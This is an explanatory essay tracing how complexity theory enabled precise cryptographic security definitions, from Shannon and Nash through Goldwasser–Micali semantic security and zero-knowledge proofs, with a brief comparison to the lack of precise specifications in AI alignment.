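# How complexity theory made cryptographic definitions possible, and whether alignment has an equivalent

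## What did cryptography lack before complexity theory?

Cryptography is the study of how to keep information private and establish who sent it. In its oldest problem, a sender wants to get a message to a receiver over a channel that an eavesdropper can read, such as a telegraph line or radio link. The sender uses a cipher to turn the message (the plaintext) into unreadable ciphertext, and the receiver reverses the procedure. The eavesdropper cannot do the same without the key, a secret string that the sender and receiver share and that the cipher takes as a second input. Cryptographers assume that the eavesdropper knows everything about the cipher except the key, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the 1880s.

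For most of cryptography's history, people considered a cipher secure if nobody had broken it yet. In the 1980s, cryptographers began to write definitions of security exact enough to prove theorems about. They could do this because computational complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve a problem, had already given them a notion of an efficient algorithm, a set of apparently hard problems, and a way to compare the difficulty of different problems. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have no agreed definition as precise as these, and it is unclear whether any existing mathematics could give them one. Cryptography is a useful comparison because we can identify what it lacked and date fairly exactly when that became available.

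Before complexity theory, cryptographers used mathematics mostly to count keys. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, recount how writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, including the algebraist Cardano, inferred a cipher's strength from its very large number of possible keys. But many keys don't make a cipher secure. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a fixed scrambling, has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. Newspaper readers still solve such ciphers as puzzles, because e makes up about 13 percent of the letters in English text and its replacement is easy to spot. After enough ciphers defended by counting keys had been broken, cryptographers gave up on proofs and certified new designs by having skilled people attack them.

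### Perfect secrecy and its price

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, brought proof back to cryptography. He is best known for information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message carries. Diffie (2015) argues in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* that Shannon's classified report of 1945 already developed the ideas of information theory in order to study ciphers, although readers commonly suppose that he built the theory first and then applied it to ciphers. The public version of the cryptographic work is *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

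Shannon's definition starts from what the eavesdropper believes. Before she intercepts anything she has some idea how likely each message is; write P(m) for the probability she gives to message m. After she sees a ciphertext c she may revise it to P(m | c), the probability of m given c. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

P(m | c) = P(m).

Under perfect secrecy, an eavesdropper learns nothing new about the message by intercepting the ciphertext. The definition puts no limit on her ingenuity, computing power or time, so a cipher that meets it is safe from any attack on the ciphertext.

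One cipher that meets it was already in use in the 1920s. In the one-time pad, sender and receiver share a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender combines the two bit by bit using an operation called XOR, which gives 0 where message and key agree and 1 where they differ. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101, and the receiver recovers the message by combining 1101 with 0110 again. An eavesdropper who has only 1101 can try all sixteen keys, but each gives a different message. The key 1101 gives 0000, for example, and the key 0010 gives 1111. Because the sender picked the key at random, every possible message had the same one in sixteen chance of producing the ciphertext 1101. So if the eavesdropper thought there was a 70 percent chance that the message was 1011 before she saw the ciphertext, she has no reason to change that estimate afterward.

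Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, however the cipher is designed. If a cipher has perfect secrecy, seeing a ciphertext c doesn't change the probability of any message, so every message with a nonzero prior probability must remain possible. For each of these messages, some key must therefore encrypt it to c. These keys must all be different, because the receiver who decrypts c with a given key must get a single message. There must then be at least as many keys as messages. Since there are 2ⁿ messages of n bits, the key needs at least n bits.

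The parties also cannot use a key twice. If the sender also encrypts 0010 with the key 0110, the second ciphertext is 0100. Combining the two ciphertexts, 1101 and 0100, cancels the key and gives 1001, the same result as combining the two plaintexts. Goldwasser (2002), in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, states the general bound that the secret the parties exchange in person must be as large as the total entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, of all the messages they will later send remotely. Anyone who wants to encrypt a gigabyte must first have a gigabyte of key delivered securely. This is practical for embassies sending a few cables, but Diffie and Hellman judged it prohibitively expensive for nearly everybody else.

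### Shannon and Nash on the labour of breaking a cipher

Ciphers with short keys fail Shannon's definition, but a short ciphertext can still be ambiguous. Diffie and Hellman give the example of XMD, produced by a substitution cipher, which could stand for *now*, *and* or *the*. No amount of computing will decide between them. As the ciphertext gets longer, fewer keys yield sensible English, until only one does. Shannon put that point at about 30 letters for simple substitution, though Diffie notes an arithmetic slip in the 1945 report, and his corrected figure would be nearer to 40. Beyond that point the ciphertext determines the message, and the sender is protected only by the work needed to find it.

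In the last part of his 1949 paper, Shannon defined the "work characteristic" of a cipher, W(N), as the average work needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext, and suggested measuring it in man-hours. He then asked how a designer could be sure that W(N) is large against every method of attack, including methods nobody has thought of. The designer could try to describe all the cryptanalyst's methods in general terms and build a cipher to resist them, or could build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious, such as a large system of complicated simultaneous equations. The problem of good cipher design, Shannon wrote, is "essentially one of finding difficult problems".

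Cryptographers today take roughly this second route. Shannon could not take it, because the only basis for calling a problem "laborious" was experience. People had tried to solve large systems of equations and found it slow. Man-hours depend on the person and the calculating machine, and nobody had a way to make claims about every possible method of solving a problem, rather than just the known ones.

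John Nash, the mathematician now famous for his work in game theory, addressed the same gap in January 1955, when he was an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote to the US National Security Agency (NSA) about a cipher machine he had invented. *John Nash on cryptography* (Nash, 1955), a transcript of the correspondence, considers a cipher whose key holds r bits. Once the enemy has intercepted about r bits of ciphertext, Nash reasoned, the key is more or less determined, so in principle the cipher is no longer secure. Its security then depends on how long it takes to compute the key. The enemy can always try all 2ʳ keys, but the designer can make r large enough that this is hopeless. Weak ciphers have shortcuts. A cryptanalyst can solve a substitution cipher one letter at a time, for example, so the labour grows only like r² or r³. Nash proposed to classify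 ciphers by this rate of growth, and he conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers the labour grows exponentially with the length of the key. If so, unbreakable ciphers were feasible and the contest between code-makers and code-breakers would end.

Nash added that he could not prove the conjecture, even for one special type of cipher, and did not expect anyone to. The NSA replied in March that his machine did not meet its security requirements, and described it in an internal note as providing "only limited security". Johnson (2012) reports in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* that modern researchers have found the machine easy to break. The letters did not influence the field because, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation, they stayed in the agency's records centre until a review in 2011.

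In *The Cryptography of John Nash*, the cryptographers Rivest and Shamir credit Nash with anticipating complexity theory by a decade and modern cryptography by two. Markus Kroetzsch is more cautious. In a comment that appears alongside the transcript, he finds no sign that Nash thought hardness could become a precise mathematical property. That caution seems partly right, because Nash had a good conjecture about difficulty but no theory in which to state it. He took the decisive step of measuring difficulty by its rate of growth instead of in man-hours, but he still spoke of "sufficiently complex" ciphers and of probabilities that experienced people might guess at.

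### Polynomial time, P and NP

Complexity theory came within two decades. It built on the Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Turing had used it to show that no algorithm can solve some problems. Researchers then asked how much computation the solvable problems take. Cook (1982) counts Michael Rabin, in 1960, among the first to ask explicitly what it means for one function to be harder to compute than another. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns defined the running time of a Turing machine as a function of the length of its input. At about the same time (1964–65), Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately identified one class of running times as reasonable.

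An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, measured against the length n of its input in bits. Adding two n-bit numbers by the school method takes a number of steps proportional to n, and multiplying them takes about n². Factoring an n-bit number by trial division, which tries every possible divisor, can take 2ⁿᐟ² steps. At n = 200, multiplication takes some 40,000 steps and trial division about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about forty trillion years. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n bounds its number of steps, so school multiplication qualifies and trial division does not. The class P consists of the problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm.

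Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "feasible", since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless in practice. Vadhan's *Computational Complexity* (2004) defends the choice on the grounds that the class P seems to stay the same when computing technology changes. Cobham had already made the same point about different mathematical models of a computer. Shannon's measure of work in man-hours lacked this robustness. A claim that a problem lies outside P also covers every algorithm, including those nobody has invented.

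The second class, NP, holds the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, even if they are hard to find. For example, nobody has published a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer, but anyone can quickly check a proposed list of factors by multiplying them together and testing that each is prime. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are equal, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

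Between 1971 and 1973, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently identified problems in NP to which every other problem in NP can be translated in polynomial time, so that a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of NP. These problems are called NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 familiar problems are NP-complete, including versions of the travelling salesman's search for a short route. Nash's earlier conjecture can also be stated in these terms. Johnson points out that it would imply P ≠ NP, and that it is stronger because it would also rule out running times between polynomial and exponential.

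Cryptographers needed two additions, randomised algorithms and a security parameter. A randomised algorithm may flip coins as it runs and must give the right answer with high probability on every input. Repeated runs can make the chance of error as small as one likes. Cryptography needs such algorithms because a cipher's users choose their keys at random, and an attacker may use randomness too. The security parameter is a number n that corresponds roughly to the length of the key. The designer wants the honest users' work to grow polynomially in n while the attacker's grows faster than any polynomial. The users can then widen the gap as far as they wish by picking a larger n, with only a modest increase in their own work.

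### What Diffie and Hellman took from the new theory

Diffie and Hellman connected cryptography to complexity theory in 1976. They wanted strangers to be able to communicate privately over a network without first sending a key by courier, and they proposed public-key encryption, in which each user publishes one key for encrypting and keeps another for decrypting. No such system can meet Shannon's standard, because the public key determines the private one, and an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could search until she found the match.

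Diffie and Hellman distinguished "unconditional" security, which withstands any amount of computation, from "computational" security, under which an attack exists but takes too much computation to carry out. Complexity theory gave them a way to classify the difficulty of the attack. If encryption runs in polynomial time, then breaking the cipher is a problem in NP, because anyone who guesses the key can check the guess by encrypting a known message and comparing the result. This limits how hard any practical cipher can be to break. As Vadhan explains, if P equals NP, there is an efficient algorithm that breaks every efficient cipher whose messages are longer than its key.

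Diffie and Hellman hoped to build ciphers directly on NP-complete problems, and tried the idea on the knapsack problem. In this problem, someone secretly chooses some numbers from a public list of whole numbers and publishes their total. Computing the total is easy, but recovering the choice from it is NP-complete. Some knapsacks are still easy to solve. If the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the binary digits of the total show which were chosen. If there are 100 numbers of 32 bits each, so many choices share a total that about 2³⁸ tries will find one that fits, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for a search of every choice. The theory of NP-completeness concerns the worst case, in which there are some inputs that no fast algorithm can solve, but a cipher needs problems that are hard for typical keys. Diffie and Hellman recognized this, and also that the proofs linking NP-complete problems to one another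 break down when worst-case time is replaced by typical time. They wanted instead a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert for almost every output.

They still expected complexity theory to provide proofs of security, and wrote that proof might come "full circle" and again become the best way to certify a cipher. Goldwasser recalls that in 1976 people had high hopes of soon settling P versus NP, and of then finding ways to prove that breaking a given cipher takes at least a certain number of steps. Neither happened, and by her account, as of 2002 nobody had proved that any NP-complete problem needs more than a number of steps proportional to the length of its input. Complexity theory did give cryptographers a language for stating assumptions about hardness, which turned out to be very useful even without the theorems.

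Diffie and Hellman did not define what an attacker must be unable to do for a cipher to be secure. They listed what she might have to work with (ciphertext alone, some matching plaintext, or the encryption of any messages she chooses), and they called a task infeasible if the computing resources it needs are "finite but impossibly large". This left open whether a cipher is secure if she can read half of a message but not all of it. Blömer's *Randomness and Secrecy* (2006) dates the answer to 1984, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published semantic security, a version of Shannon's standard for eavesdroppers with limited computing power.

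### Alignment, training and specification

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as its designers or users intend, including where they cannot check it. A large language model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming. Developers choose a program with billions of adjustable numbers and a way of scoring its output, and an automatic procedure, called training, adjusts the numbers until the output scores well over a vast collection of examples. The program with its final numbers is the trained model. A specification is a precise statement of what a system should do, against which one can judge its behaviour. For example, a sorting program must output the same items as its input, in ascending order. Shannon's equation P(m | c) = P(m) is another specification, which a cipher either satisfies or does not. A training score covers less than a specification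 because it reflects only the examples that came up and what the scorer noticed. A plausible wrong answer can score as well as a right one when the scorer cannot tell them apart. Developers do publish long descriptions, in ordinary language, of how they want their models to behave, but nobody has an equation like Shannon's for even an everyday request such as a fair summary of a contract.

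## How can "no attacker learns anything" be stated precisely?

No public-key cipher can satisfy Shannon's equation, so after 1976 cryptographers needed a definition of security against an eavesdropper with limited computing power. The obvious requirement, that she be unable to recover the message from the ciphertext, is too weak because a cipher can meet it and still reveal a great deal about the message.

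RSA, the public-key cipher that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978, originally turned a given message into the same ciphertext every time. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) gives the example of someone using such a cipher to send a whole number from 0 to 10. An eavesdropper can read the message without inverting the cipher, by encrypting all eleven numbers with the public key and finding the one that matches the ciphertext she intercepted. The cipher may still be hard to invert in the usual sense, since that claim concerns messages drawn at random from a range too large to search.

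A cipher can also leak part of a message. Choose a prime p and work modulo p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, which covers every nonzero remainder. The even powers give 2, 4 and 1, which are the squares modulo 7, and the odd powers give the numbers that are not squares. For a large, suitably chosen p, nobody knows a fast way to recover x from the x-th power of such a base. But anyone can quickly test whether that power is a square modulo p, and so learn whether x is odd or even. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, used this example to show that a function can be hard to invert and still expose a particular bit. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compare encrypting with such a function to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close friends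 will still recognise the wearer, and strangers can see their height and hair colour.

Goldwasser and Micali cared about single bits because they wanted people to be able to play poker over the telephone, and a player who learns the colour of a hidden card has an unfair advantage. Richard Lipton had already found a one-bit leak in an earlier scheme for telephone poker. Players could use the cipher without noticing such a leak. Goldwasser later observed that a security system has no visible result except the guarantee that nobody can crack it, so a system without a proof is in a sense worthless.

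Every deterministic public-key cipher leaks something. At the least, the eavesdropper learns whether the message is one of those whose ciphertext ends in 0, though Sloan concedes that this fact is of no particular interest. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, argues against trying to rule out only harmful leaks. Which leaks do harm depends on how people use the cipher, so designers would have to reassess the harm for every new use, and attackers tend to try what designers dismissed as far-fetched. Goldwasser and Micali aimed to rule out every leak. This requires the sender to flip coins while encrypting, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts, though each ciphertext still decrypts to only one message.

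### The security game

Randomness alone does not make a cipher secure. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gave a definition of security that cryptographers now usually present as a game. A challenger plays the honest users, and the adversary is any algorithm that tries to break the scheme.

1. The challenger generates a public key and a private key for security parameter n, and gives the adversary the public key.
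2. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin, encrypts m₀ or m₁ accordingly, and gives the adversary the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was, and wins if the guess is right.

The scheme is secure if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time adversary A, there is a negligible function μ such that

Pr[A wins] ≤ ½ + μ(n).

An adversary that ignores the ciphertext wins half the time, so a scheme is secure if adversaries can do hardly better than that. The definition has to allow the small extra term μ(n), because an adversary can always guess a private key at random and check whether it works. The guess is very rarely right, but it raises the chance of winning slightly above one half.

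The word "every" means the designer doesn't have to list methods of attack. Cryptanalysts will invent new ones after the cipher is in use, and Goldreich argues that the only assumptions a designer can justify about an adversary concern its computing power. Letting the adversary pick the messages removes another assumption, about what people will send. It can choose "yes" and "no", two numbers between 0 and 10, or whichever pair it finds easiest to tell apart. A deterministic cipher fails because the adversary can encrypt m₀ itself, compare the result with the challenger's ciphertext, and win every time. The two messages must have equal length because a longer message usually produces a longer ciphertext, so the definition does not protect message length.

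Goldwasser and Micali took the class of adversaries and the parameter n from complexity theory, but they had to work out for themselves what the adversary should see, what it should choose and what should count as success. Their version divides the adversary into a "message-finder", which looks for two messages, and a "line-tapper", which reads the ciphertext and outputs 0 or 1. They compared how often the line-tapper outputs 1 on encryptions of each message. If it does so on 52 percent of encryptions of m₁ and 50 percent of encryptions of m₀, the difference is 0.02. In the game, an adversary that guesses m₁ when the line-tapper outputs 1, and m₀ otherwise, is right 52 percent of the time on m₁ and 50 percent of the time on m₀, or 51 percent overall. Its advantage over blind guessing is always half the difference, so if one is negligible, so is the other.

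Goldwasser and Micali also modelled both parts of the adversary as circuits, networks of logic gates built for one key length, instead of as one program for all lengths. They pointed out that an eavesdropper can choose her method after seeing the public key, and circuits allow for this. Their theorems also hold for ordinary randomised algorithms.

The definition allows two messages to have ciphertexts that are easy to tell apart, as long as no efficient adversary can find those messages. Sloan's example is the private key. Nobody who has only the public key can produce that message, so neither the definition nor Goldwasser and Micali's proof that their scheme is secure covers a user who encrypts her own private key. This can happen when someone encrypts a disk that stores the key.

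### When is a probability negligible?

A function μ is negligible if, for every polynomial p, μ(n) is smaller than 1/p(n) for all large enough n. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n³ and 1/n¹⁰⁰ are not. Goldreich explains the threshold by saying that a rare event should stay rare however many times an efficient adversary repeats the attempt.

Suppose an attack finds a user's private key with probability 1/n³. At n = 100 that is one chance in a million, but an adversary that attacks a million users, each with a separate key, has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one key. If it attacks n⁴ users, or a hundred million, it is practically certain to succeed. Since n⁴ is a polynomial, the repeated attack still runs in polynomial time. If the success rate were 2⁻ⁿ, a hundred million attempts at n = 100 would have less than a 10⁻²² probability of success. In general, an adversary can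 use polynomially many independent attempts to turn a success rate of 1/p(n) into near certainty, but not a negligible one.

Small advantages in the game grow in a similar way. Suppose someone encrypts the same bit 10,000 times with fresh randomness, and the eavesdropper's test outputs 1 on 52 percent of encryptions of 1 and 50 percent of encryptions of 0. The expected number of 1s is about 5,200 if the bit is 1 and 5,000 if it is 0, with a standard deviation of about 50 in either case. If she guesses 1 whenever the count is above 5,100, she is right about 98 percent of the time.

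If μ is negligible and q is a polynomial, then q(n)μ(n) is also negligible. This is because, for any polynomial p, the product p(n)q(n) is a polynomial too, so μ(n) is eventually smaller than 1/(p(n)q(n)), and q(n)μ(n) is then smaller than 1/p(n).

Goldwasser and Micali needed this property because their scheme encrypts a message one bit at a time. Suppose an adversary outputs 1 on 50 percent of the encryptions of 000 and 56 percent of the encryptions of 111. Changing one bit at a time gives the sequence 000, 100, 110, 111, and at least one of its three steps must account for two or more of the six percentage points. If it is the step from 100 to 110, the adversary can be used to attack the encryption of a single unknown bit. Anyone who holds that encryption can put it in the middle, encrypt a 1 and a 0 to go on either side, and run the adversary on the result. The adversary will output 1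 at least two percentage points more often if the unknown bit is 1 than if it is 0. So an adversary with some advantage on ℓ-bit messages yields one with at least 1/ℓ of that advantage on single bits. If every efficient adversary's advantage on single bits is negligible, its advantage on whole messages is at most ℓ times as large, which is still negligible. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument, and Goldreich traces it to Goldwasser and Micali.

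The definition concerns only what eventually happens as n grows. The function n^(−log₂ n) is negligible because its exponent grows in size without bound, unlike n⁻¹⁰, whose exponent is fixed. Yet at n = 128, n^(−log₂ n) is 2⁻⁴⁹ and n⁻¹⁰ is 2⁻⁷⁰, about two million times smaller. The two are equal at n = 1,024, and the negligible function is smaller only beyond that. At n = 4,096, it is 2⁻¹⁴⁴ and n⁻¹⁰ is 2⁻¹²⁰. A proof that an adversary's advantage is negligible therefore does not limit that advantage at any particular key length.

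Goldreich points out that the theory doesn't depend on using polynomial time as the limit of what is feasible. One could instead choose some faster-growing running time T(n) and call functions below 1/T(n) negligible. He also notes that the honest users' running time should have a fixed and preferably small polynomial bound, while an adversary's bound can be any polynomial.

### A scheme that meets the definition

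Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts each bit as a square or a non-square modulo N, the product of two secret primes. In a toy version, the receiver picks the primes 7 and 11 and publishes N = 77 together with y = 6, which is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt the bit 0, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with 77 and sends r² modulo 77. To encrypt the bit 1, the sender sends 6r² modulo 77. With r = 2, the bit 1 becomes 6 × 4 = 24. With r = 3, it becomes 6 × 9 = 54. With r = 10, the bit 0 becomes 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77.

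The receiver decrypts by checking whether the ciphertext is a square modulo 77. A number that shares no prime factor with 77 is a square modulo 77 if and only if it is a square modulo both 7 and 11. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9.

| Ciphertext | Remainder modulo 7 | Remainder modulo 11 | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3, not a square | 2, not a square | 1 |
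| 54 | 5, not a square | 10, not a square | 1 |
| 23 | 2, a square | 1, a square | 0 |

For large primes, the receiver can test for squares without listing them. She raises the ciphertext to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo each prime p. The result is 1 if the ciphertext is a square modulo p and p − 1 if it is not.

The choice of y matters because anyone can quickly calculate the Jacobi symbol, which shows whether a number is a square modulo exactly one of the two primes, without knowing the primes. If the receiver had published y = 3, which is a square modulo 11 but not modulo 7, the Jacobi symbol would have exposed every encryption of 1. With y = 6, the symbol is the same for all ciphertexts. Thirty numbers can occur as ciphertexts, fifteen for each bit, and the random r makes each bit's fifteen equally likely.

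Anyone can factor 77, but when N has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret, nobody has published an efficient way to tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart. Gauss discussed the problem in 1801. Goldwasser and Micali proved that their scheme meets the definition if the problem is hard.

It is an inefficient way to send a message. If N has 2,048 bits, each bit of the message becomes 2,048 bits of ciphertext, so a one-kilobyte message takes up two megabytes.

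### Shannon's idea for a limited eavesdropper

Goldwasser and Micali gave a second definition, semantic security, which is closer to what a user of the cipher wants than a guessing game about two messages. Suppose a construction firm encrypts its bids, and an eavesdropper knows from experience that 80 percent of them exceed a million dollars. Without seeing the ciphertext, her best strategy is always to guess that the bid exceeds a million, and she is right 80 percent of the time. The cipher is semantically secure if no polynomial-time adversary that sees the ciphertext can be right more often than this by more than a negligible amount, and if the same is true for any other fact about the message and any other set of prior probabilities.

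Formally, a fact is a function f of the message, such as its first letter, its length in words or the whole message. The adversary may choose f after seeing the public key, and f need not be easy to compute from the message, or computable at all. The 1982 paper's definition had covered only yes-or-no facts that an efficient algorithm could work out from the message.

Semantic security keeps Shannon's idea but not his equation, which fails for Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. In the toy version, 24 can only be an encryption of 1, so once the eavesdropper sees it, the probability that the bit is 1 becomes 100 percent, whatever it was before. The ciphertext contains all the information about the message, and semantic security limits how much of that information an efficient algorithm can extract.

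A direct proof of semantic security would be awkward to write because it must cover every possible fact and every set of prior probabilities. The game involves only two messages and one coin, and the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose first that an adversary can win the game with messages m₀ and m₁. Then semantic security fails for a sender who uses only those two messages, each half the time, because the adversary can guess correctly more than half the time which one she sent.

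The converse is harder to prove. Suppose an algorithm guesses f(m) from the ciphertext with probability ε above the best blind guess. Its answers must then depend on the encrypted message, since otherwise it would do no better than a blind guess. Goldwasser and Micali fix one message and show that, when others are drawn at random according to their probability, at least a fraction ε/10 of the draws give a message on which the algorithm answers noticeably differently. The message-finder can therefore find a suitable pair by sampling, and the line-tapper can tell the two apart by running the algorithm and checking for an answer that is more common with one than with the other. A scheme that withstands the game is therefore semantically secure.

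### Yao's rival definition

Yao (1982) approached the problem through information theory, studying how much information a feasible computation can extract. In Sloan's account of Yao's definition, Alice wants Bob to learn a long series of messages, and Bob can compute only in polynomial time. If she has a thousand yes-or-no messages, each equally likely to be yes or no, she must send him about a thousand bits. Suppose Bob already has the encryptions of all the messages, but not the private key. The cipher is secure if Alice must still send as many bits, on average, as she would if he did not have the encryptions.

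By the mid-1980s there were three definitions, and as originally published they did not agree. Sloan, whose thesis includes joint work with Micali, attributed this to "minor technical choices". He fixed these and proved all three equivalent, and Micali, Charles Rackoff and Sloan published the result in a journal in 1988. Sloan took the agreement as evidence "that the right formalization of the notion of security has been reached". Logicians make a similar argument about computation, since Turing's machines and several quite different definitions of an algorithm turned out to describe the same functions.

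People had overlooked whether the sender chooses the message before or after the public key is available, and the repairs showed that this matters. Sloan compares the first case to a telephone call in which Alice says she has a message and Bob then generates a public key. In the second, Bob's key is already in a public directory, so Alice's message may depend on it. The three definitions agree with one another in each case, but the two cases have different standards of security.

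Rackoff (1990), in *A Basic Theory of Public and Private Cryptosystems*, calls rigorous definitions of security "usually overly liberal", including those in his own paper with Micali and Sloan. He writes that under most of them, one can modify a secure system so that it still counts as secure, but an attacker who chooses some of the messages can trivially break it. For example, a secure cipher could be changed to send a message unencrypted whenever the message equals the public key. If the sender always chooses the message before the key exists, this will almost never happen, so the cipher still counts as secure. But an attacker who can see the key and influence what the sender writes can make it happen at will.

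All three definitions assumed an eavesdropper who only listens, so proving them equivalent could not reveal that they did not cover attackers who alter messages. In the toy scheme, an attacker who intercepts 24 can multiply it by the public number 6 and pass on 67, the remainder when 144 is divided by 77. The receiver finds that 67 is a square modulo both 7 and 11, and decrypts it to 0 instead of 1. The attacker has flipped the bit without learning what it was, which can do great harm if the message is an instruction to a bank. Goldwasser and Micali said that they were modelling a passive line-tapper and that other attacks existed. Cryptographers later adapted the game to stronger attackers, for example by letting the adversary ask the challenger to decrypt other ciphertexts before guessing.

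### Indistinguishability beyond encryption

Nothing in the comparison of two ciphertexts depends on their being ciphertexts. Let Xₙ and Yₙ be two ways of generating random strings, one pair for each n. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm D, the difference

|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]|

is negligible. D plays the part of the line-tapper, and an encryption scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can find two messages whose encryptions an efficient algorithm can distinguish.

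This gives a definition of randomness that helps with Shannon's requirement that keys be as long as the message. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that is computationally indistinguishable from a random string of the same length. Suppose it stretches 128 bits to 256. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so an observer with unlimited time could try every seed and would almost always know whether a string came from the generator, but an efficient observer cannot tell. Two people who share a short seed can each stretch it into a long pad and use it like a one-time pad. If an efficient eavesdropper could learn more about the message than she could with a truly random pad, her method would distinguish the generator's output from random strings, which by definition no efficient method can do.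 The existence of such generators rests on unproved assumptions about hard problems.

### Simulation and zero knowledge

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) applied the idea to proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that a statement is true. Proofs usually reveal more than the truth of the statement. For example, a prover could show that 6 is not a square modulo 77 by revealing the factors 7 and 11, but the verifier could then decrypt every message encrypted with that modulus.

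To define how much a verifier learns, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff distinguished knowledge from information. A verifier who is sent a hundred random bits receives a hundred bits of information but no knowledge, because she could have produced them herself by flipping coins. Their example is a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If he can write conversations himself that nobody could tell from the real ones, the call would teach him nothing.

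Their first protocol resembles the encryption scheme. To check that 6 is not a square modulo 77, the verifier flips a coin to decide whether to send r² or 6r² modulo 77, for a random r, and asks the prover which she sent. If 6 is not a square, a prover who knows the factors can always tell. If 6 were a square, both kinds of number would be random squares and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so after twenty correct answers the verifier is convinced. The prover has told her only the results of her own coin flips, which she already knew. She could have written out the whole exchange alone. A program that does this is called a simulator.

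A dishonest verifier can learn more from this protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that she can send numbers she made without following the protocol, and the prover will then tell her something she may be unable to compute. If she intercepts the ciphertext 54, she can send it to the prover and learn which bit it encrypts. They gave a more complicated protocol that reveals essentially nothing even to a cheating verifier, and their definition of zero knowledge covers every verifier strategy that runs in polynomial time. For each strategy, there must be a polynomial-time simulator that, given only the true statement, produces output computationally indistinguishable from what the verifier would have after talking to the prover.

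Goldreich calls this approach the simulation paradigm. A definition describes what an adversary could obtain by harmless behaviour, and requires that nothing it does in the real system gets it anything substantially better. This avoids having to list everything that could go wrong, which Goldreich considers impossible. For a proof, the harmless behaviour is computing from the fact that the statement is true alone. For semantic security, it is guessing about a message without seeing its ciphertext.

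At first, cryptographers had zero-knowledge proofs only for certain statements in number theory. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, extended them to every problem in NP, assuming secure encryption exists. Its protocol proves that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. The prover knows such a colouring. In each round she shuffles the three colours at random and puts each point's colour in a digital locked box, which hides the colour but prevents her from changing it later. The verifier picks one connection, and the prover unlocks the boxes at its two ends.

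If no valid colouring exists, at least one connection must have matching colours at its ends or a box that does not hold a colour. In a network with 100 connections, a cheating prover therefore has at least a 1 percent chance of being caught in each round, and her chance of surviving a thousand rounds is at most about one in 23,000. An honest prover reveals only two different random colours in each round, because she reshuffles the colours between rounds.

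The simulator does not know a valid colouring, so it colours the points at random and locks the boxes. Whichever connection the verifier asks about, its ends have different colours about two times in three. When they match, the simulator leaves that attempt out of the record and starts the round again. Since the verifier cannot see inside the unopened boxes, she cannot tell the finished record from a real one. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a prover can translate any other statement in NP into a question about colouring a network and use the same protocol.

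## Which hard problems can carry a definition of security?

A definition that limits adversaries to polynomial time is useful only if there is some task they cannot do. Diffie and Hellman hoped to find such tasks among the NP-complete problems, but recognised that the theory of NP-completeness covers only the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be extremely rare.

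*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) gives satisfiability as an example of an NP-complete problem that can be easy on random inputs. The problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition names three variables and forbids one of the eight ways of setting them. If 1,000n conditions are picked at random, a given setting meets all of them with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰ⁿ, or about 10⁻⁵⁸ⁿ. There are only 2ⁿ settings, so almost certainly none of them works. A program that always answers "no" is therefore right on nearly every such list.

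The same can happen with a cipher that hides the message behind an NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as everything in NP) if the first half of the key is all zeros, and otherwise sends the message unencrypted. No fast algorithm breaks it for every key unless P = NP. Yet with 128-bit keys, only one user in 2⁶⁴ gets any protection. In the course notes *FoC*, Goldreich (2008) calls schemes that are hard to break only in the worst case useless.

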